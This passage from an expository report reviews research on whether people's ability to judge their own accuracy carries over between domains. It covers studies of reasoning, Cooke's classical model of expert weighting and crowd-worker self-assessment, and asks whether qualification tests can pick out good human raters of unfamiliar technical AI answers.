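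The correction for performance and habits also depends on how people form their confidence, which psychologists still dispute. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) reports simulations of several theories, and under most of them meta-d'/d' still varied with performance in some conditions.

Tiredness can also raise the correlation between two tests taken in the same session, as Lee's were. General intelligence could link the scores as well. In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, the correlations remained after adjusting for cognitive ability, so intelligence probably doesn't explain them entirely. But ability tests are noisy too, so adjusting for their scores removes only part of the influence of ability. The role of intelligence may matter to an employer only because, if it is responsible, a conventional ability test would be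 a simpler way to select raters.

Finally, tasks that mix easy and hard items tend to inflate efficiency scores, because people can be confident about the easy ones and doubtful about the hard ones. In Grenoble, the circles differed by 1 to 25 dots, and the general-knowledge questions also varied widely in difficulty. These two tasks had the highest correlation of any pair. Programs that adjust difficulty don't avoid the problem, because they give different people different mixes of easy and hard items. As Guggenmos points out, someone whose attention wanders may cause larger adjustments and so get an inflated score.

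Rahnev recommends using a single level of difficulty where possible. That makes sense for a psychologist who wants to isolate metacognition, but a rater's work will mix easy and hard items, and an employer wants to know whether the rater can tell them apart. A test with only one level of difficulty would not measure that.

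## Whether the link extends to reasoning and technical knowledge

To choose between the two answers about the cracked weld, the pharmacist has to follow each step of an explanation and know enough metallurgy to notice a false one. Psychologists have mostly tested metacognition on tasks that require neither, such as comparing two circles of dots in about a second or recognizing words from a list. General-knowledge quizzes come closer, but they test isolated facts. So even if the link between vision and memory were settled, an employer still wouldn't know whether it extends to technical reasoning, which far fewer researchers have studied.

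### How people judge their own reasoning

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reviews research on why people accept answers like 10 cents. Researchers ask participants for the first answer that comes to mind, have them rate how right it feels, and then give them time to think again. People whose first answer feels right spend little time rethinking it and rarely change it.

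Ackerman and Thompson argue that people infer whether their reasoning is sound from clues, much as they do with their memories. One of the most pervasive clues is fluency, or how easily an answer comes. In one experiment they describe, participants saw a problem followed by a proposed solution and judged whether it was correct. They accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when the solution appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds. This experiment is especially relevant to AI raters because participants judged solutions that someone else had supplied.

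Fluency can even make a harder problem seem easier. Pronounceable anagrams such as HIWEN are harder to solve than unpronounceable ones such as HNWEI, but people expect them to be easier because they can pronounce them. People are also more confident when they reason about familiar material, yet they may reason worse because they rely on what they already believe about it instead of checking whether the conclusion follows.

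Agreement among the answers that come to mind is often a better clue. People are less confident when a problem suggests two conflicting answers than when it suggests only one, and the problems that suggest conflicting answers are in fact harder. People can also sense some of their mistakes. On puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, they report a stronger feeling that they made an error after wrong answers than after right ones.

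All three clues could mislead the pharmacist. Both answers about the weld are easy to read, but that is because the AI system writes well. She remembers hydrogen from her chemistry courses and has never heard of filler wire, so the hydrogen answer feels more familiar. A welding engineer might think of a third explanation and start to doubt both answers. The pharmacist can't, so she may feel she has no reason to doubt them.

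Long explanations cause a different problem, since Ackerman and Thompson report that people lower their standards the longer they spend on a question. In some experiments, people eventually gave answers they were only 20 percent confident in, even though they could have said "I don't know". Recording raters' confidence would at least let an employer identify such answers.

If this account is right, people who tend to feel sure of their answers should feel sure in most subjects, because they use the same clues everywhere. Their sensitivity should carry over less well, for the reason that supporters of separate abilities give.

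### Reasoning alongside other tasks

The part about confidence has fairly good support. In *Confidence and Information Seeking in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Wei (2021) tested 135 people online on a perceptual task with dots and a task that required probabilistic reasoning. In the second task, participants uncovered as many tiles as they liked in a grid of 25, then said which of two colours was in the majority and how confident they were.

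This task is useful because the chance of being right is known. Suppose someone has uncovered six blue tiles and three yellow ones. Blue has a majority if at least 7 of the 16 hidden tiles are blue, and the probability of that is 77 percent if each is equally likely to be either colour. Wei measured people's bias by subtracting this probability from their stated confidence. Bias on the tiles correlated at 0.35 with average confidence on the dots, where the program had adjusted the difficulty for each person.

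People who were more confident about the dots also uncovered fewer tiles (a correlation of −0.34). An employer might care about this, since a rater who generally feels sure may stop checking sooner, but neither correlation measures sensitivity.

West and Stanovich (1997), in *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence*, compared less similar tasks. They had 123 students take a knowledge test and play a game of motor skill, predicting their score before each round of the game. Students were overconfident on both tasks, but their confidence was to a considerable degree specific to each. However, those who kept overestimating their game scores after seeing earlier results were also more overconfident on the knowledge test. This suggests that some people generally resist bad news about themselves. This finding is again about bias, and neither task involved much reasoning.

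The most useful figures on sensitivity come from *Do You Know What You Don't Know?* (Dentakos, 2019), a dissertation based on the same 136 students as *Does domain matter?*. The students took multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, financial calculation and probability calculation, and rated their confidence after each answer. One financial question was how long someone who earns $2,000 a month and spends $1,850 would take to save $750. Students had calculators, so they mostly had to work out what to calculate.

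Dentakos measured sensitivity with a statistic called gamma. It takes every pair made up of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, and ignores pairs with equal confidence:

gamma = (pairs where the right answer got higher confidence − pairs where the wrong one did) / (all pairs with unequal confidence)

The averages on the three tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.43, so the right answer got the higher rating in roughly 70 percent of these pairs. To measure calibration, Dentakos took the gap between a student's average confidence and the share of questions the student got right, then reversed it so that a high score meant a small gap.

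| Pair of tests | Correlation in calibration | Correlation in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and financial calculation | 0.34 | −0.17 |
| General knowledge and probability calculation | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Financial and probability calculation | 0.49 | 0.08 |

All the correlations were significant for calibration, but none were for sensitivity. The bottom row matters most because the two calculation tests had the same format and called for similar skills. If sensitivity carries over anywhere within reasoning, it should have done so between them.

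The correlations in calibration partly reflect ability. Suppose two students use the confidence scale in the same way and both average 74 percent confidence, but one gets 70 percent of the questions right and the other 50 percent. The first has a gap of 4 points and the second a gap of 24. On each test, at least 113 of the 136 students were overconfident, so a higher score at the same level of confidence would usually have made a student look better calibrated. Calibration correlated with the share of right answers at 0.50 or more on every test.

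Short tests weaken the measured correlations in sensitivity. After Dentakos removed questions that almost everyone or almost no one got right, the tests had 16 to 21 questions, and a typical student made between seven and nine mistakes on each. Rahnev's average split-half correlation of 0.42 for 50 trials would imply a reliability of only about 0.22 for 20 trials. If so, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.11, which would be statistically significant in only about one in four studies of 136 people. The correlation of 0.08 between the two calculation tests is therefore compatible with either a fairly strong link or no link.

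Other studies of reasoning show a similar pattern. Ackerman and Thompson conclude that confidence and overconfidence are consistent across reasoning tasks, while sensitivity is less consistent. They note that people with better sensitivity also tend to reason better, which makes it harder to separate metacognitive ability from skill at the reasoning task itself.

The psychologists Bornstein and Zickafoose found an exception outside reasoning. Like an employer screening raters, they wanted to assess people in a known domain and use the result to estimate how those people would do in another. In two experiments, both overconfidence and sensitivity correlated positively between general knowledge and eyewitness memory. This is encouraging for screening, but both tasks depend on remembering facts, and Mazancieux and colleagues found no robust relationship in the early research on this question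 as a whole.

In the second experiment, telling participants they were overconfident lowered their confidence without improving their sensitivity. Ackerman and Thompson describe the same outcome when researchers taught university students to solve difficult syllogisms (short logical arguments with two premises). The students became less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

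*Investigating Metacognition across Domains*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, may add to this evidence. It draws on research into perception, memory, learning and science reasoning, and ends with a study of whether metacognition generalizes across three domains. The university has embargoed it until December 5, 2026, and the public abstract gives no results.

### Dots and national incomes

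Comparing confidence ratings between domains is risky because people may use the scale differently for factual questions than for perceptual ones. Lisi, Pabst and Wood (2025), in *Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions*, avoided ratings by having participants make decisions in pairs. For example, participants chose which of two countries had the higher GDP per person, then chose again between two new countries. The correct answer to the second question was on the right of the screen if their first answer was correct, and on the left if it was wrong. Participants knew this, so someone who was sure of her first answer had good reason to favour the right-hand option next.

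How strongly she favours it reveals her confidence. Suppose that positive impressions of the second pair point to the option on the right. An ideal decision-maker chooses that option whenever her impression is above this criterion:

criterion = σ × z(1 − c)

Here c is her confidence in the first answer, σ is the amount of noise in her impressions, and z is the same conversion as in the formula for d'. If she was guessing, c is 0.5 and the criterion is zero, so she has no preference for either side. If c is 0.8, the criterion is −0.84σ, so she chooses the right-hand option unless her impression favours the left by more than 0.84σ.

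People can depart from this ideal in two ways. They may consistently misjudge how noisy their impressions are. For example, someone who believes that σ is 1.5 times its true value will be 75 percent confident when she should be 84 percent confident. Lisi and colleagues call this confidence bias, and an employer can correct for it. A person's estimate of σ may also vary at random from one question to the next, so that equally good evidence sometimes makes her very confident and sometimes doesn't. They call this confidence noise, which an employer can't correct for.

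The researchers combined two new experiments with data from two published ones. People were more underconfident on perceptual tasks than on knowledge tasks, where the bias was small or absent but confidence was noisier. The perceptual result agrees with *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments* (Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2002), which describes people as generally underconfident about what they see and overconfident on cognitive tests.

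Lisi and colleagues believe their findings challenge the idea of a single metacognitive process. But as in Grenoble, a difference in averages between tasks doesn't show whether people rank in the same order on both. The two new experiments, with 21 and 23 people, were also too small to show much about ranks.

The difference in averages still matters for screening. An employer who found that candidates' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on a dot task would probably overestimate how well it predicts accuracy on factual questions, even if the same candidates did best on both.

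### General science and climate change

There may be subjects in which hardly anyone's confidence indicates whether they are right. Fischer and Fleming's *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains* describes a 2019 survey of German citizens by Fischer, Said and colleagues. Respondents judged whether statements were true or false and rated their confidence. Some statements were about general science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and others were about climate change, such as whether human activities are the main cause of rising greenhouse gases. People's confidence tracked what they knew about general science but not what they knew about climate change.

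The format was the same, and both sets of questions were about science. Fischer and Fleming suggest misinformation as a possible cause, since it could make people doubt what they know or feel sure of things that are false. They cite later research by Han and Dunning which suggests that the problem is more likely to be too little confidence in correct beliefs about the climate than too much in incorrect ones.

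Like the results from Lisi and colleagues, this is a comparison of averages and doesn't rule out a general ability. But if almost everyone's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy in a subject, hiring the people with the best metacognition does little to help an employer. Welding isn't politically contested, so this problem may not affect judgments about the weld, but it might affect answers about vaccine side effects, even though that subject is much closer to the pharmacist's field.

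Fischer and Fleming also describe a study that suggests a more general link, between visual metacognition and how people handle a technical subject. Climate sceptics had worse metacognition than other people on an unrelated visual task, and they were less likely to revise their beliefs about the climate after seeing new evidence. However, Fischer and Fleming caution that effects in this field tend to be small, and the study linked visual metacognition to people's beliefs, not to how well they could judge their own answers about the climate.

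The way information is presented can also affect how well people judge their own answers. In another study, political decision-makers interpreted graphs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When a graph broke with convention, for instance by using taller bars for smaller quantities, they made more mistakes and their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. A rater's sensitivity could therefore change with the layout of an AI system's answer, even on the same subject.

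### Which position the evidence favours

Very few researchers have measured sensitivity on reasoning and on something else in the same people. Apart from the tests by Dentakos, there are two main examples. The study that Rouault and colleagues describe found no correlation between a visual task and one that involved reasoning. In the Grenoble study, efficiency on a letters-and-digits task did correlate with efficiency on the other tasks, but adding up a few digits is very different from following an argument about steel. None of these studies asked people to evaluate explanations in a field they didn't know.

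This evidence gives little support for a strong general metacognitive ability. Confidence carries over to reasoning, as it does to nearly every domain, but sensitivity mostly does not. The weak link between nutrition and economics in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* suggests that sensitivity also carries over poorly between areas of knowledge.

The view that abilities are partly shared fits the evidence best, though only by a small margin. It can explain why people rely on fluency and familiarity in every subject but judge their answers well in some and badly in others. The comparison favors it unfairly, however, because it is compatible with almost any pattern of correlations. One of its more specific versions, with a separate factor for cognitive tasks as in *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, implies that sensitivity should correlate between financial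 and probability calculation. Dentakos found a correlation of only 0.08 between them.

Longer tests would help show whether the abilities are partly shared or separate. With 20-question tests, researchers would need about 1,800 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. With tests long enough to reach a reliability of 0.8, the 136 students in Toronto would have been just enough.

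## Selecting experts and crowd workers by test questions

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants often need numbers that nobody has measured, so they ask experts. The experts disagree, sometimes widely, and the engineers have no answer key to show who is right. The pharmacist's employer faces much the same problem. Since the late 1980s, risk analysts have also asked their experts questions with known answers and given more weight to those who do well. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which companies pay people online for small tasks, have tried selecting workers by how well they predict their own test scores. These trials are among the closest to the screening the employer has in mind, though neither group set out to discover whether metacognitive ability is general.

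### Weighting experts by their record

In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method that risk analysts now call the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have since used it with more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects from volcanoes to public health.

In the method Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*, experts answer two kinds of questions. Target questions are the ones the analysts need answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. The range between the first and last numbers should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

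Each expert then receives two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, depends on where the true values fell. An expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, and over many questions the intervals should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, gives the formula for how far an expert departs from this:

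mismatch = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here N is the number of questions, each s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and each p is the share that should have. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert with perfectly judged ranges would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts get this probability from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

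Suppose an expert answers ten questions, giving a range and a middle number for each. If one true value falls below her ranges, one falls above, and the other eight split evenly around her middle numbers, she scores 0.83. If two fall below and two above, with the rest still split evenly, she scores 0.10. With three below and three above, she scores 0.002, so four extra misses cut her score by a factor of more than 400.

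The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. An estimate that 5 to 10 percent of a population has been exposed to a hazard is more informative than an estimate of 3 to 90 percent. Analysts multiply the two scores. Information typically varies between the experts on a panel by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy varies by a factor of thousands, so an expert can't make up for frequent misses by giving narrow ranges.

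Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their combined scores. The analysts choose the cut-off at which the weighted panel scores best on the calibration questions. They then use the weights to average the experts' answers to the target questions.

Rothlisberger and colleagues used the model to estimate the damage that invasive species arriving on ships had done to the Great Lakes. Their nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about 2006 figures that US agencies had not yet published, such as the commercial catch and the number of days people spent fishing for sport. The best expert had a statistical accuracy of 0.45, and the worst scored less than one in a hundred million. The worst expert also gave the most informative answers to the target questions, meaning very narrow ranges. Only two experts passed the cut-off,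 and their combined answers had a statistical accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for all nine with equal weights.

The experts in other panels did little better. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 with 322 experts, all established in their fields. Only 87 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the usual threshold in hypothesis testing, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing, since in a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke describe, experts' ratings of one another matched their years of experience and publications but not their performance.

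### How ranges differ from confidence ratings

Statistical accuracy reflects metacognitive bias more than sensitivity. It shows whether an expert's ranges are too narrow or too wide overall, but not whether she gives wider ranges on the questions where she is further from the truth. If all her ranges were equally wide and 90 percent of them contained the true value, she could score very well, but her ranges wouldn't help identify her worst estimates.

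A risk analyst and an employer of raters might judge the same person differently, as an example from Cooke shows. Two forecasters each state the chance of rain on 1,000 days, giving 5 percent on 100 days, 15 percent on another 100, and so on up to 95 percent. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated percentage of days in each group. For the second, it never rains when she puts the chance below half and always rains when she puts it above. Cooke calls the second forecaster "massively inaccurate" and objects to a common scoring rule because it scores her higher than the first, at 0.835 against 0.665.

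He has a point if an analyst will use the stated probabilities in a risk calculation. But an employer who needed yes-or-no answers would want the second forecaster. If both had to choose between "rain" and "no rain", she would be right every day, while the first would be right on 75 percent of days. She is badly underconfident, but an employer who knew that could treat every forecast above 50 percent as "rain".

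One version of the classical model comes closer to using confidence in single answers, because it gives an expert less weight on questions where she is unsure enough to give an unusually wide range. Fixed weights gave a better combined score in only six of the 33 studies. However, the analysts calculated these scores on the same calibration questions they had used to set the weights.

### Clemen's criticism and Cooke's reply

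The same objection applies to the model's most impressive result. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies, and that the score was 3.4 times as high on average. But the weights should do well on this test, because analysts had tuned them to the same questions.

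In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions also works well on new questions. Analysts can rarely check this directly because they seldom learn the answers to their target questions. They learned them in only two of 45 earlier studies and none of the 33 later ones. Clemen therefore removed one calibration question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about one time in five.

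Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another thinks it has a 20 percent chance. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert has done better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast for heads rises to 68 percent. But the analyst tests this forecast on the removed tail, to which it gives only a 32 percent chance. The same thing happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood used to score the forecasts falls to about one hundredth of what it would be with the 50 percent forecast.

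The bias is real, although Cooke's example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model. He also gives an example from a study of how pollutants spread through the air, which had 23 calibration questions. Removing a single question could lower one expert's weight from 0.77 to 0.41 or raise it to 1, depending on the question.

This is a good reason to distrust Clemen's method. It also casts doubt on using a short test to learn something lasting about a person, since a score that depends so heavily on one question in 23 can't be very reliable. Cooke's own simulations support this doubt. He compared an expert with perfectly judged ranges to a severely overconfident one, whose 90 percent ranges contain the true value only 60 percent of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher statistical accuracy 24 percent of the time on a test of five questions, and 14 percent of the time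 on a test of ten.

### Testing the weights on other questions

To avoid Clemen's bias, Colson and Cooke removed several questions at once. They set the weights on 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the other 20 percent, repeating this for every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to set the weights on eight and test them on two.

Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. But their average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. In one study, which nobody claims is typical, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights.

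On new questions, the performance-weighted panels had only about 75 percent of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones, but about twice the information. Multiplying the ratios for both parts of the score gives 1.5, close to the overall advantage of 1.4. The gain therefore came from narrower ranges, with some loss of accuracy. Colson and Cooke consider the loss small because statistical accuracy typically varies by a factor of about 10,000 within a panel.

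Averaging the ranges of experts who disagree produces a wide range, and wide ranges contain the true value more often. If one expert's range runs from 10 to 20 and another's from 40 to 50, their average runs from a little over 10 to a little under 50. A whole panel can therefore have good statistical accuracy even if almost everyone on it is overconfident, so its accuracy doesn't show that the test picked the worse experts.

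For the same reason, a few experts will usually give a narrower combined range than the whole panel, even if an analyst picks them at random. A fairer test of selection would compare the experts who did well with a random group of the same size. Cooke argues that, at worst, the selected experts would be no better than randomly chosen ones on new questions. That may be acceptable to an analyst who mainly wants narrower ranges, but an employer who pays for a test needs it to pick better people than random selection would.

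Performance weights had a larger advantage in panels where the best expert had a higher statistical accuracy (rank correlation 0.50), so the method seems to work better when the panel includes a good expert. The number of calibration questions made no visible difference, though it varied only from 7 to 17. Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of these assessments of it, and other researchers have reported mixed results. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but not when they looked at 40.

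### Calibration questions from outside the field

All of these tests used questions from the experts' own field, as the model's supporters recommend. Colson and Cooke rule out general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. They cite early work in which experts did no better than other people on such questions, and the experts' results did not predict their performance in their own field. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, add that calibration questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions, because they see no reason to expect someone who does well on one type of task to do well on another.

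That would rule out testing the pharmacist on medicines and then relying on her confidence about welds. But good calibration questions are hard to find, so analysts may be tempted to use whatever they can get. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) tested this in *What is a Good Calibration Question?* by setting performance weights with question sets that included many "irrelevant" questions, ones that analysts would ordinarily place outside the field. They then compared how performance weights and equal weights did on questions they had held back.

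Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score but not on statistical accuracy. Using relevant rather than irrelevant questions to set the weights made no appreciable difference.

Someone who believes in a general metacognitive ability could reasonably see this result as good news for the employer. If irrelevant questions work as well as relevant ones, perhaps people who know the limits of their knowledge in one field also know them in another, and a test on medicines would be enough.

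The other findings make that reading less likely. Experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different domains. When the questions were irrelevant, a panel's score on those used to set its weights did not accurately predict its score on new ones. Statistical accuracy also did not improve, as it should have if the weights had identified people with a general talent for judging their own uncertainty.

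Relevant and irrelevant questions may instead give similar results because neither predicts very well who will be accurate. This explanation fits all of the findings above, along with Colson and Cooke's results. Performance weights could still improve the combined score with either kind of question, because concentrating the weight on a few people makes the ranges narrower. A habit of giving narrow or wide ranges may also carry over between fields, as average confidence does. This explanation is only an inference, and a comparison with randomly chosen experts would help test it.

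Hemming and colleagues recommend equal weights when analysts can't find relevant questions, even though irrelevant ones did no worse in their own study. The advice makes sense because an analyst who uses irrelevant questions gains no accuracy and can't tell from the scores whether the weights will work on the target questions. She also risks giving no weight to the one person who knows the answer.

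The employer's equivalent would be to stop ranking candidates by how well they judged their own answers about medicines, and to treat them all alike until someone can write questions about welds. The study doesn't show what to do when the fields are close, such as welding steel and welding aluminium. Hanea and colleagues say researchers still don't know how well experts extrapolate to adjacent domains.

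Hemming and colleagues also advise analysts to look for other ways to improve judgments, and discussion may be one. Hanea and colleagues describe a procedure in which experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise the estimates privately. Experiments suggest that this can improve individual judgments and usually improves those of the group. An employer could try something similar with two raters who disagree about a weld, although they won't learn much metallurgy from each other if both lack that knowledge.

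### Crowd workers who predicted their own scores

*It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing* (Gadiraju, 2017) describes a much cheaper way to screen people. Gadiraju and four colleagues gave crowd workers a short test, followed by one question asking how many answers they thought they had got right.

In the first trial, 300 workers judged whether five tweets were positive, negative or neutral. Of these, 110 got at least four right, and 70 of the 110 also predicted their score to within one point. The researchers invited these 70 by email to judge 30 more tweets, and 50 did so within a week. A comparison group of 50 other workers only had to get at least four of the five test tweets right, and went straight on to the same 30. The workers who had also predicted their scores accurately got about 94 percent of the 30 right, against about 78 percent for the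 comparison group, although the two groups' average scores on the five-tweet test were almost identical, at 4.4 and 4.3.

An improvement of over 15 points from one extra question would be remarkable, but the selected workers had also answered an email and come back for more work, so they may have been more diligent. Gadiraju acknowledges this but thinks the difference is too large for diligence to matter. That doesn't follow, because diligence can make a large difference to work as dull as labelling tweets. Scores in the comparison group were also more than three times as spread out, which suggests that some very poor workers pulled its average down. Workers like that may not have answered the email.

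The passing rule also meant that the extra question could reject only people who had done well but thought they had done badly. Everyone who passed had at least four out of five, so nobody could overestimate their score by more than one point, which the rule allowed. Some of the 40 people the question rejected may have guessed and got lucky. They would have been right to doubt themselves, and the employer right to drop them, but it would be strange to call this selecting people for accurate self-assessment. A worker who knew the rule could write "4" every time and never fail the self-estimate part.

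The second trial avoided the problem with the emails. A hundred workers checked online advertisements for used cars, answering for each one whether the seller had declared any damage, whether the pictures showed damage or other faults, and whether the stated mileage fitted the pictures. The first three advertisements were the test, and all the workers went on to check ten more whether or not they passed. Of the 64 who got at least seven of the nine test questions right, 49 also predicted their score to within one point. Those 49 answered 89.6 percent of the questions on the remaining advertisements correctly, compared with 84 percent for all 64.

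The gain is smaller, but it is more convincing because the workers did everything in one session. At least one of the reported figures is probably wrong, though. The averages imply that the 15 workers the extra question removed got only about 66 percent right, but the reported spread of scores among the 64 workers is too narrow to allow such a big gap.

In both trials, workers were tested on the same task they went on to do, judging tweets or cars. The results may help an employer who can write test questions about welds, but they don't show whether good self-assessment on medicines would carry over to welds. Gadiraju warns against assuming that competence in one domain applies to others.

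In another part of the research, which did cross domains, workers answered 15 logical reasoning questions and then suggested tags for two pictures. A tag counted as reliable if at least ten workers suggested it. For a picture of the solar system, the top quarter of workers on the reasoning test suggested 31 different reliable tags and the bottom quarter 18. For a car engine, the figures were 25 and 8. This shows that performance on one task can predict performance on a very different one. But the researchers ranked these workers by their reasoning scores, not by how well they had judged themselves, and people who make an effort on one task may simply make an effort on the next.

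The reasoning test came in eight versions, based on American school grades 5 to 12. On average, workers in the bottom quarter overestimated their ability by about 30 percentile points. Part of that gap may come from grouping workers by their scores, since the bottom quarter on any short test includes people who had bad luck and whose estimates were reasonable. Workers in the top quarter tended to underestimate themselves on the easiest version but shifted towards overestimating as the questions got harder. A candidate who judges herself well on an easy test may therefore become overconfident when the work is too hard for her.

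### When almost everyone is overconfident

An employer could instead compare each candidate's average confidence with her accuracy and hire those with a small gap. Cau and Spano (2025) tried to sort people this way in *Beyond Awareness*. They had 128 participants predict whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants stated their confidence and learned after each item whether they were right. Cau and Spano classed participants as well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 points of their accuracy.

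That left 11 people. One was underconfident, and the other 116, or 90.6 percent, were overconfident.

Twenty items are too few to make this distinction reliably for any one person. Someone with a 70 percent chance of getting each item right and an average confidence of exactly 70 percent would fall within the 5-point limit only about half the time. Some of the 11 were probably lucky, and a few of the 116 were probably unlucky. But bad luck would have made about as many people look underconfident as overconfident, so it can't explain the overall result.

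An employer who applied this rule would reject nine out of ten candidates. Some of them would be worth hiring, because the gap measures only bias, which the employer can correct for.

Telling people that they are overconfident doesn't seem to help much. In a second experiment with 159 people, Cau and Spano told participants whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then asked them to make 20 more predictions. Those who worked alone became no more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy no better. Those who received an AI system's predictions improved, but largely because they moved towards its answers and stated confidence without examining them critically. This is discouraging for anyone who wants people to check an AI system's work.

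Hiring specialists may not solve the problem either. Cau and Spano describe research by Han and colleagues that compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but when they chose a wrong answer, they were at least as confident in it as the non-experts were. A specialist would get more answers right, but an employer still couldn't assume that she would hesitate before a mistake.

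Some screening methods don't use confidence ratings. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and the score is the number of correct answers. A high score suggests that a candidate checks her first thought before accepting it, but the score also depends on arithmetic, and she may already know the most famous puzzles. The test doesn't measure her metacognitive sensitivity either. Knowing when to check is also of limited use to someone who can't tell a good explanation of a cracked weld from a bad one.

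Questionnaires about thinking style are another option. Cau and Spano measured how much people enjoy mental effort and how willing they are to weigh evidence against their own views (open-mindedness). In the first experiment, neither trait made a difference to accuracy or to how well confidence matched accuracy. In the main part of the second, people who scored high on open-mindedness were more accurate.

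Testing for the mistake an employer wants to avoid may work better. Swaroop and colleagues, whose work Cau and Spano also describe, found that a few well-chosen probe questions could identify people who rely too much on an AI system's advice. They also found that adjusting the AI assistance to each person then improved the joint performance of people and AI.

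## From a qualification test to unfamiliar technical AI outputs

To test the employer's plan directly, researchers could give a group of raters qualification items and ask for a confidence rating after each answer. The same raters would then judge AI answers to questions in a technical field none of them knows, using questions for which the researchers have an answer key. The correlation between raters' metacognitive efficiency on the two tasks would show how well the qualification test picks out the right people.

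Nobody seems to have published a study of exactly this kind. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) may come closest, drawing on production logs and offering a "trait theory" of how much a reviewer adds to a human-AI system. Such logs could show whether the same reviewers stay valuable over time. But answering the employer's narrower question requires confidence ratings and known answers on both the test and the unfamiliar work.

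Detecting the correlation also takes many people, nearly 200 if its true value is 0.4 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5. Some existing projects have that many raters, and others have confidence ratings or tests with known answers, so the employer has to combine evidence from projects designed for other purposes.

### What current tests record

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of problems for checking whether AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry help students learn or just hand over answers. Undergraduates, doctoral students and workers from the recruitment site Prolific checked the problems. Everyone first took a ten-question test in their assigned subject and needed eight right answers to pass. The Prolific workers all had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 24 of the 33 passed. They also had to match the researchers'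 labels on at least 80 percent of a practice batch.

In the qualification test, workers read exchanges between a student and a tutor, each labeled with a type of risk, and judged whether the label was right. Passing allows at most two mistakes. On ten such questions, someone who guesses passes about one time in 18, and someone who gets 70 percent right in the long run passes 38 percent of the time. That is reasonably strict for such a short test. But Hazra and colleagues describe no confidence ratings, and they would have learned little from them, because anyone who passes has made so few mistakes.

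Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, set a separate test for each topic. Their raters watched videos explaining 20 research papers. To rate the videos about a paper, a person had to answer correctly seven of ten questions about the paper's background. The questions left out the paper's own contributions because the videos were supposed to teach those. Passing the test for one paper didn't qualify a rater for another, so an employer who followed this method would have to test the pharmacist on welds before sending them a question about welds, even if they had already passed a test about medicines.

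The video raters also reported how difficult they found the work and how much effort it took. Difficulty ratings are closely related to confidence ratings, and they might have shown whether people struggled more on the questions they got wrong. Mondal and colleagues instead used them to mark down videos that made viewers work too hard.

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, instead used raters from a Prolific pool filtered for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters judged whether sentences written by the AI system Gemini were accurate. In the first round, 475 people were right 75.1 percent of the time on average, while an AI rater was right 87.7 percent.

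These raters could answer "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. This rule makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it would be a bad one for the pharmacist's employer because it penalizes her for admitting that she doesn't know.

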